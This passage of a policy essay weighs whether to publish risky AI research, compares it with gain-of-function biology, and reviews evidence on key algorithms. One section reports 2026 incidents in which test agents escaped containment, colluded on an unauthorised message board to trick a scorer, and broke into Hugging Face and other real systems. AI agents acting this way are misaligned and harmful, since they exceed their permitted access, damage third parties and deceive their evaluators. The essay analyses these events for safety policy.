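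If n people independently discover a harmful result, and each has a probability p of misjudging it as safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 10%, that chance is 65% for ten people and over 99% for fifty. In the earlier example of ten people holding stolen AGI code, the chance that at least one would run it was also 65%.

Everyone in this model wants what is best for the world, and their errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. But the outcome depends on the most hopeful estimate, and the more people there are making estimates, the further that one tends to be from the truth. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten people had read the same misleading argument, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the risk would be closer to 10%.

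Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy protected a small elite from scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, overriding the decisions of four governments. The paper leaves open whether they were wrong to do so.

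It proposes three kinds of remedy. The first is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if they don't know who the others are or if they still disagree afterwards. With an information hazard, sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous.

The second needs no communication. Each person asks what the result is probably worth if theirs is the most favourable opinion of all, because their decision makes a difference only in that case. Bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid below their own estimate to avoid overpaying. In the paper's numerical example, 1 is the typical size of an error. If only one person is deciding, they should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people are deciding, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and if four are, for an estimate of 1. The researchers doubt that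 many people could do this calculation in practice, partly because they would have to know how many others were in the same position.

In the third remedy, people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the simple model, if ten people each have a 10% chance of misjudging the result, the chance that a majority of at least six do so is about one in 7,000. Real colleagues share many of their mistakes, so voting would help them much less. Biologists used a version of this remedy in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

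A group can also make the opposite mistake and block a paper that should be published. If any of ten reviewers can veto a valuable, harmless paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as dangerous, the group will block it about 65% of the time. A laboratory worried about the unilateralist's curse should therefore not give everyone a veto.

Critics of the whole idea point to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved of leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They add that earlier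 societies discouraged independent thought so strongly that some extra boldness did good, whereas scientists today win prizes for being first.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He gives gain-of-function research on flu as an example of the first case, and thinks future AI may combine all three.

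This is a fair guide to where researchers should worry. The GPT-2 paper had nothing like a drug trial ahead of it, and neither does an idea posted on a forum. Wrongly withholding a result is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because a researcher can still publish a withheld result next year but can't take back a published one.

### Foreseeing what an idea leads to

A vote or a more cautious threshold is useful only if people can estimate the effects of a result at least roughly, and with research it is often doubtful that they can. Soares gave the example of probability theory, which nobody could have recognised as a step towards programs that identify cats. If ten researchers know nothing about an idea's eventual use, pooling their opinions will not help much.

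Researchers can measure some effects before publishing. For example, they can test whether a new safety technique also improves a model's general performance, and publish more readily if it doesn't. But this test doesn't measure the effects of whatever other people might build from the technique. It also wouldn't have detected the effect that worried Habryka, because the extra investment came from ChatGPT's popularity. Even after that effect had happened, he and Christiano disagreed severalfold about its size.

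Judging whole strands of research, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise, spares researchers from guessing which particular paper will matter, but it makes the task harder in another way. A researcher who followed this advice in 2019 would have had to weigh the benefits and harms of every language model that might build on GPT-2, with only GPT-2 as evidence.

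## Does the comparison with gain-of-function research hold?

If AI research closely resembled gain-of-function research, AI researchers could borrow the rules that biologists have argued over since 2011 instead of guessing at the effects of every paper. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) recommended the biologists' debate as a model for AI researchers' own discussion of openness, without claiming that an algorithm is as dangerous as a virus. They asked whether some AI results should go through a risk assessment before publication, and whether it was too early for that.

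Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, took the comparison further in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), where he wrote that AI had already had its own "lab leaks". He wanted AI companies to be required to report their accidents, but he did not want a ban like the one on dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Two activities under one name

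People compare gain-of-function research both to AI capabilities research in general and to experiments that deliberately create dangerous behaviour to study it. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a question on an online forum, tries to separate the two. It uses "capabilities" to mean the ability to do things people want, such as curing cancer, and "gain of function" to mean the ability to do things no sane person wants an AI to do, such as working out whether it is in real use. It acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary between them.

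One participant pointed out that the biological dispute is narrower than its name suggests, since nobody in it worries about giving bacteria the ability to make insulin. The equivalent in AI would be to decide which skills are dangerous, and the participant suggested that nobody should train Gato, a DeepMind model, to find unknown security flaws in software. Another participant said that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, so the danger of the new function is what matters.

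By this standard, most capabilities research looks more like the work on insulin-producing bacteria. Fouchier and Kawaoka made a virus more contagious to study contagion. A company that trains a model to write better code wants to sell that ability, and the model's skill at breaking into computers is a side effect. The side effect may be just as dangerous, but the company has much more to lose by stopping than a virologist does.

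The comparison fits more closely when researchers deliberately try to make AI systems behave badly. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, describes an approach called "model organisms". Researchers artificially induce one component of a feared failure in a model, then repeat the experiment under more realistic conditions, doing less and less to bring that component about.

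One critic complained online that many AI safety papers read like the introduction to a gain-of-function paper, in which researchers make a bad thing worse in the hope of learning how it works. But as the person who asked the forum question noted, if nobody may build even part of a system that could disempower humanity, it is hard to see how anyone could test a detector for such systems.

Dangerous-capability tests are usually milder than gain-of-function research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes between testing what harm a model can do and testing what it tends to do. Both tests can use an existing model, much as Sutton first observed how H7N9 spread between ferrets. Fine-tuning a model to be better at a harmful task, to see how close it is to being dangerous, is more like his proposal to add mutations.

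Many of these experiments could hardly cause a disaster. A weak model trained to deceive a weak supervisor is still too weak to do much harm outside the laboratory. Wain-Hobson wanted Fouchier and Kawaoka to use a harmless virus for the same reason. The drawback is that a result from a small model may not apply to a large one, just as a mutation that matters in one strain of flu may do nothing in another.

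Epstein's "No Blue Sky" principle, that researchers should not make a pathogen that would never arise in nature, helps sort the remaining cases. A participant in another online discussion reasoned similarly that if giant companies were already designing deadly viruses and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense for biologists to make such viruses first and look for countermeasures. The participant thought companies were on course to build misaligned AGI anyway, so testing safety techniques on a misaligned model would add little danger. An AI trained to be sadistic, by contrast, would probably never exist unless somebody made it to test a detector.

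This test is useful, but people will disagree about its results. The more someone doubts that misaligned AGI is likely, the more they will think that deliberately building a misaligned model adds to the danger.

### The recipe and the virus

An enhanced flu virus can start an outbreak, and a paper on how to make it can help another laboratory produce it. In AI, the model weights correspond roughly to the virus, and the algorithm and code to the paper. The fear that a key algorithm will spread is therefore closer to the fear of publishing how to make the virus than to biologists' fear of a laboratory accident.

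Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue for applying biology's dual-use rules to AI. They consider the objection that dangerous germs usually exist in nature while AI is a human invention, and reply that the enhanced H5N1 virus did not exist in nature either. The reply is fair, but biologists could at least compare the new virus with its wild relatives and with past pandemics, while AI researchers have no naturally occurring version of AGI to study.

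Advocates of secrecy often argue that no one should publish the algorithms and weights of an AGI, just as no one would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. A critic in an online discussion replied that the NIH does publish the genome of smallpox. Anyone who uses the comparison therefore has to show either that the NIH is wrong to do so or that AI research is more dangerous to share than that genome.

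Several people in the discussion thought the NIH was wrong, because laboratories can now make a virus's DNA from its sequence. Another wondered whether the sequence was harmless to anyone without a world-class laboratory. The critic thought it made more sense to control the spread of materials than of knowledge.

The critic's challenge is fairly easy to meet for model weights, because anyone with suitable computers can run them as they are, whereas somebody still has to turn a genome into a living virus. It is harder to meet for an algorithm, which also needs equipment and expertise before it produces anything. Biology offers little support for hiding instructions of that kind, since the H5N1 methods were also published in full. Biologists may be wrong to publish such things, but the fact that they do means that "you wouldn't publish a virus" is not by itself an argument for secrecy.

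### What a copyist needs

Repeating a virology experiment requires living material and skills that people mostly learn at a laboratory bench, while repeating an AI result requires engineers and computers. Code also copies perfectly, but a laboratory technique may fail when someone inexperienced tries it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that AI is easier to copy than gain-of-function research. They say that individuals and the smallest organisations can replicate a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses. Their examples include Alpaca, a language model that its makers at Stanford described as "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce". They also cite cheaper fine-tuning methods.

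These examples show that many people can make or adapt a small model, but not that a small group could train a frontier model, let alone an AGI. If AGI needs a huge training run, only large organisations could copy the method, and they would be easier to monitor than the people who might copy a virus.

Brundage and colleagues thought that limiting the spread of code would never fully prevent misuse, because well-equipped attackers could get it by espionage. They thought a combination of measures could still reduce the risk from less capable people. That could help against petty criminals, but for AGI the well-equipped copyists matter most.

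### Models that reached real systems

AI's closest equivalent to a laboratory escape came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

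METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

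Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how extensive this activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

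Almost all the data in the outside investigation came from a single week. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's account for both.

OpenAI's first announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

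| Model | What it reached | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's database, with several hundred rows of real data | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems, through malicious software that was public for about an hour | Wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped |

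The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see rare failures. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, which suggests that other intrusions could also go undetected.

### Were these laboratory escapes?

In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), the physician Ashish Jha, who has founded a company to detect biological threats, says the scenario he worries about most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program". That reasonably describes what happened at OpenAI, which had deliberately combined capable models, a hacking task and weakened safeguards, and relied on isolation for safety. Anthropic's incidents look more like the 2014 anthrax accident, since its staff also believed a precaution was in place when it wasn't.

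A running model might damage outside systems while its weights stay where they are. Before these cases, it was easy to doubt that AI could escape by accident, and one forum writer did not consider this possibility. The writer thought that a dangerous component researchers might isolate from a model could spread only if somebody deliberately put it into another model, which may still be right for components.

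The main difference from a virus, which nobody can switch off once it has begun to spread, is that a developer can shut down a model that has not copied itself elsewhere. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself to outside computers, and OpenAI stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. The incidents therefore did lasting damage only through what the agents had taken or changed. A future model that could copy itself to other computers would be much more like a pathogen.

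In another respect, a model may be harder to contain than a virus, because it can look for weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in the company's network and combined the ones they found. Fouchier estimated his risk by considering his safeguards one by one. This method would be even less reliable for an AI system that can look for a way around all of them. A test environment that safely held last year's model may also fail to hold a more capable one.

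OpenAI also did not intend to create the behaviour that caused the incident. Its investigators found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had then reinforced them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. A biological equivalent would be a strain that became more contagious while researchers were growing it for another purpose. This weakens the distinction between ordinary capabilities research and deliberate experiments, because ordinary training produced the dangerous tendency and the test gave the model an opportunity to act on it.

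Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, similarly describes them as models finding that someone had left a door open. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but it accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model took its surroundings to be.

Nobody published or stole a method for building AI in either company's incidents, and keeping algorithms secret would not have prevented them. The incidents are good evidence for stricter test environments and closer monitoring, but they provide very little evidence on whether researchers should publish papers.

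Publication did play a small part at OpenAI, where agents that had reached the internet read the paper and public code for ExploitGym and used them to cheat. A related risk, raised in the forum question, is that code posted online may end up in the training data of future models. Both are reasons to be careful about publishing the details of a safety test, but that would restrict publication much less than Yudkowsky wants.

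### Whether a defence exists

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems and began investigating with open models before OpenAI contacted it. One of the models that helped was Chinese, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). In a statement included in OpenAI's July announcement (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

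His company's business depends on open models, but he has a point about defenders, who could use these models without asking a competitor for permission. Attackers can use them too, and OpenAI expects open models to match its research model's abilities soon. The defence also began only after the agents had broken in.

Software makers can at least repair the flaws that agents exploit, and OpenAI reported the ones it found in outside software. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for disclosing software flaws therefore applies, and AI looks less like virology in this field than the comparison suggests. Brundage and colleagues warn that such defences reach large companies and governments first. Small firms, poorer states and individuals are safe only if somebody builds protection into the products they already use or offers it cheaply.

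The comparison with a pandemic virus is much stronger for an AGI that its developers can't control, because the equivalent of a vaccine would be a solution to alignment, which nobody has. But this version of the comparison depends on a system that nobody has built. People who think AI will remain a tool for hackers and those who expect uncontrollable AGI can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the comparison fits.

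### Who pays for the research

American rules on gain-of-function research work mainly through grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that governments lack this power over the main AI developers, which raise their money privately. Strict rules in one country might also do little about misuse in another. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still want to apply the biological framework to AI, partly because it would show that politicians take the technology seriously.

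The leading AI companies would have little to lose under rules enforced by withholding federal grants, like a biotechnology company that takes none. The symbolic value of such rules is a weak substitute for financial pressure. But the leading AI companies are few and large, so a government that passed a law could find them more easily than it could find every laboratory able to grow flu.

The funding difference also affects a plan that some people worried about AI have discussed. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* describes suggestions to campaign against gain-of-function research partly to learn how to get dangerous AI banned. A failed campaign in biology would do less harm than a clumsy attempt to regulate AI, which might turn the industry or a political party against all such rules. The piece expresses uncertainty about whether the lessons would carry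 over.

The United States has since adopted a kind of ban on gain-of-function research, but it is poor preparation for restricting AI research. Campaigners could learn from it how hard it is to define dangerous research, but not how to stop a private company from doing profitable work.

### Defining the dangerous kind in advance

In 2007 the American biosecurity board listed seven kinds of biological experiment that deserve special concern. Grinbaum and Adomaitis try to find a counterpart for each in AI. Some of their matches are close, such as comparing experiments that make a biological agent more harmful to AI models that improve cyberattacks. Others are loose. For experiments that change the range of hosts a germ can infect, they offer the falling cost of AI, which allows more people to misuse it.

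They conclude that the framework covers research on large language models, and on generative AI in general. This is the main weakness of their proposal, because biologists use the categories to pick out a small number of experiments from a very large field, and a category that contains the whole field can't do that. The authors don't want to prohibit such research, so they would still need another way to decide which projects to examine.

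Biology has not solved this problem either. *Five Things* argues that the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are so broad that they cover routine work, such as making harmless microbes resistant to antibiotics. The policy applies only if the work could also have a serious effect on society. This should exclude most such cases, but reviewers have to judge which work meets the condition.

Another problem is that AI developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers should treat a finished model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but researchers can't use it to decide whether to begin an experiment or publish an idea.

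Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. By this definition, the same ability might be dangerous in the hands of a novice who could not otherwise attempt an attack, but add almost nothing to what an expert can do. Reviewers would therefore need more than a list of impressive skills. They would have to say whom they were worried about before they could classify any capability as dangerous.

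Danger is easier to identify in advance when researchers create it on purpose. A team that trains a model to deceive its supervisors, or removes its safeguards before testing its hacking ability, can describe the danger in a proposal because it knows what it is trying to produce. An engineer looking for a more efficient training method usually can't describe in advance what dangers the method might create.

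### What survives

Biology's experience is most useful for these deliberate experiments. Before starting one, a laboratory can ask whether the behaviour would arise anyway, whether a weaker model would show the same thing, and whether the test environment would contain the model if it proved more capable than expected. Somebody outside the team should check the answers, because the people who choose to do a risky experiment are likely to be those least worried about it. OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to run their hacking tests, but both found out too late that they had misjudged containment.

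The comparison gives much less guidance on whether to publish an algorithm. Biologists mostly tried to control experiments and materials, and had little success withholding results. An enhanced virus is also dangerous whether or not anyone understands it, but an algorithm is dangerous only if it gives readers much of what they lack, so the case for withholding one depends on how far it would move a competitor toward AGI.

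## Does advanced AI depend on a few key algorithms?

How much a leaked algorithm would help a competitor depends on how much of the remaining work it replaces. Yudkowsky guessed that a project's key ideas and lessons would save someone copying it 90% of the labour. One leak could save that much if a single algorithmic idea, or core insight, supplies most of what is missing for AGI. If AGI instead needs 1,000 equally valuable ideas, each leaked idea saves the competitor 0.1% of the research, and hundreds would have to leak before the project was in trouble.

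The history of language models only partly fits either picture. The transformer, an idea that can be described briefly, accounts for much of the progress in training efficiency, but the gains went mainly to developers who could afford to train large models.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether a small team's AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI later published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

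*Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) says the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. One team might find a large insight and build an AI around it. If that AI finds the next insight faster than all the other teams combined, its lead grows with every step, and within weeks it might know more than everyone else put together. If the remaining insights are small, the other teams can share theirs and keep up.

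Yudkowsky drew his evidence largely from people and apes. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related, yet humans dominate chimpanzees and no chimpanzee can do science, which suggests that a modest change in brain design can add a great deal of ability. He also noted that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that human reasoning has many known faults, which a better design might avoid.

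Hanson thought culture explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Language let people pass on what they had learned, but this helped only once they could pass on enough of it. He thought the faults in human reasoning might be a trade-off for thinking quickly and with little effort. Both men could explain the same facts, and nobody can rerun human evolution to test their explanations.

Hanson preferred to argue from the history of technology, where most of the value comes from many small innovations. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart planned to use his tools to build better tools, much like an AI that improves itself, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart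 much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

If AI also needs many supporting inventions, a spy who learns a project's main idea still has most of the work to do. But a learning algorithm may need fewer of them than office software, which has to suit millions of people, so Engelbart's failure is only loosely relevant to AGI.

Hanson also expected an AI's abilities to come mainly from a vast store of knowledge and plenty of computing power. He gave Cyc, a huge hand-built database of logically connected facts, as an example of the right approach. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, counts Cyc against him. He was more accurate about the importance of knowledge and computing power, since language models get most of their abilities by training on enormous amounts of human text. But they learn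 from that text with a fairly simple, general algorithm, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for the optimism about scaling that he associated with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Yudkowsky still didn't believe that a version with 300 trillion parameters would match a human.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views also lead to different advice about leaks. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows if information leaks, because the others can copy the leader. He advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate to encourage whatever narrows the gap. By this reasoning, leaks make the world safer, but Yudkowsky fears them because they also help careless competitors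 catch up.

### An algorithm still to be found

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, holds a view much closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never become AGI and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that will. He counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

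Byrnes thinks the human brain proves that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with similar structures, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it didn't change much after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet this one design let people invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so AI researchers have at least one very powerful algorithm left to find.

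This is a good argument that a fairly compact algorithm exists, but a weaker argument that the algorithm would be easy to use. A person takes decades to learn what an adult knows, and even a small genome has room for many separate tricks. Byrnes expects computers to learn much faster than children, and researchers to find any missing tricks in the 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes's estimates are extreme. He guesses that someone could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he thinks it will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, estimates that the same step will take millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands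 of people or groups around the world could then train a superintelligence.

In such a world, a careless developer would lack almost nothing except the method, so the case for keeping it secret would be as strong as possible. But Byrnes doesn't expect secrecy to achieve much. For it to help, one group would need a long lead, excellent secrecy about its algorithms, and the willingness to use its lead for testing. He thinks this could gain months at best. Secrecy would also rule out public assessments of the risk and most outside work on alignment. And he expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online, whom he considers almost impossible to regulate.

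One objection is that companies have spent billions on AI, so somebody would already have found an algorithm this good. Paul Christiano argues along these lines in a discussion with Yudkowsky, saying that the more people have searched a field, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. Byrnes answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. But nobody was spending billions on finding a better suitcase. His other example, the Riemann hypothesis, is more convincing. Nobody has proved this famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame, and the proof may still turn out to be elegant.

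In a detailed reply under Byrnes's post, a commenter accepts that a new approach might appear but expects it to develop more gradually. Early versions would be inefficient, so they would first become useful on huge clusters of computers. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. The commenter also points out that an expert could explain the simple core of language models in about 30 pages, yet it still took many years of research to get this far.

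The 30 pages are a good reason to doubt that a simple algorithm would produce a sudden leap, but an algorithm that took years to develop can still spread quickly if it leaks. Researchers needed those years to find out what belongs in the guide, and a thief who steals it can skip most of them.

### What 809 models show

Byrnes's argument concerns a method nobody has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines existing methods and estimates how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better techniques. Its data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

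A score can't go above 100%, so equal improvements in a model don't always add the same number of percentage points. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

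The period effect measures progress shared across the field. The developer effect measures a company's own advantage, or "secret sauce", which may include its data and engineering as well as its algorithms. The remainder covers what is specific to one model.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. That growth adds about 2.9 to the log-odds (log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 3.7, and 3.7 × 0.79 ≈ 2.9). The period effect, which measures shared progress, grew by 0.69. This is the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

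| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | × 18 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | × 2 |
| Company's own advantage | +0.3 | × 1.3 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | × 0.27 |
| Total | +2.5 | × 13 |

The score rose from 30% to 85%. On these estimates, the extra compute alone would have raised it to about 89%, and shared progress alone to about 46%. GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size, so the last contribution is negative. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale.

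Techniques mattered much more for small models. The small developers in the sample would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match the most efficient developers. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when the small developers are included.

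The study reveals little about the leading companies' methods, which a thief would presumably most like to know. Its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to rule out that they had no advantage. These companies rarely disclose their compute, so the researchers used outside estimates. When they left out these companies' models, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model. Compute then contributed 1.5 to the change in log-odds instead of 2.9, while shared progress still contributed 0.7. Compute remained the largest factor, but by a much smaller margin. This second comparison needs some caution because its components don't add up to the total that the paper reports.

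The 809 models are also far from independent, because many are other people's fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. A company's advantage can also come partly from distillation, such as training a small model on a larger model's answers, so somebody who stole the recipe for an efficient small model might still need the large one.

The study barely covers reasoning models, which have since become the standard kind. The researchers excluded ten of them because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When the researchers included these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

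A more basic limitation is that a regression can only compare the methods in its data. Nearly all these models are transformers, so the benefit of using a transformer is included in the regression's constant term and can't be estimated separately. Before 2017, an analyst comparing only older designs could have found that scale explained nearly everything and still have missed the transformer. The results are therefore good evidence that no company had a large secret of this kind by early 2025, but they can't show that Byrnes's algorithm doesn't exist.

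### One idea that grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. They trained LSTMs, as well as small transformers with and without various later improvements. Most of the individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM. This is less than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the separate gains, because the effects of several improvements partly overlapped.

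The transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extended to the amounts of compute that developers were using, the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times for 2017 and 352 times for 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data, also matters more at scale. It contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6.

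The three factors multiply to about 3,400. Measured by logarithms, so that the gains add instead of multiplying, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. These estimates are an enormous extrapolation, since the largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the trend changes the result a lot. But they are the best evidence from modern AI for Yudkowsky's side, because a single design, simple enough to explain in a conversation, may have contributed more than all the other improvements combined.

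It also partly supports Hanson's view, because the design was so valuable only to developers who used vast amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for developers with very little compute, a decade of better algorithms brought perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. A leaked idea of this kind would therefore help a large company far more than a small group.

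A key algorithm would also be hard to recognise. An idea that looks modest in a small experiment may be very valuable in a large model, and one that makes a small model slightly worse could still make a large one better. A researcher who publishes after a reassuring small experiment may therefore reveal more than they realise. But readers would need to run expensive experiments of their own to find out how valuable the idea is, which supports Gao's view that ideas are easy to come by and evidence is scarce.

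### Why estimates of progress disagree

If algorithms improve quickly, a project has more to lose from a leak, but estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023. RAND's researchers cited an eight-month halving time from the research organisation Epoch AI, which is equivalent to 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed 4 times, and other estimates range from about 6 times to between 16 and 60.

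Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from measuring different things. The data of Mertens and colleagues contain both a low and a high figure. Their shared progress of 7.5 times in somewhat over a year and a half is about 3.5 times a year. The nearly 8,000-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% took at most 26 months, which is more than 60 times a year. The first figure is an average over the whole field. The second tracks the most efficient small model at each date, whose efficiency may come from unusual data or from training on a larger model's outputs. It measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a level others have already reached, not how fast the frontier moves.

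Byrnes examines several of these estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) and argues that Epoch's figure counts some old ideas repeatedly. Suppose developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then train larger models without ever improving their algorithms again. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, Epoch's method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years. According to Byrnes, the lead researcher behind the estimate has largely accepted this point.

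He thinks Amodei's figure may count hardware twice. If a company buys more chips, it may get only 40% of their theoretical speed instead of 60%, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If engineers then restore the 60%, the company might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at full value would count the same gain twice by adding that improvement.

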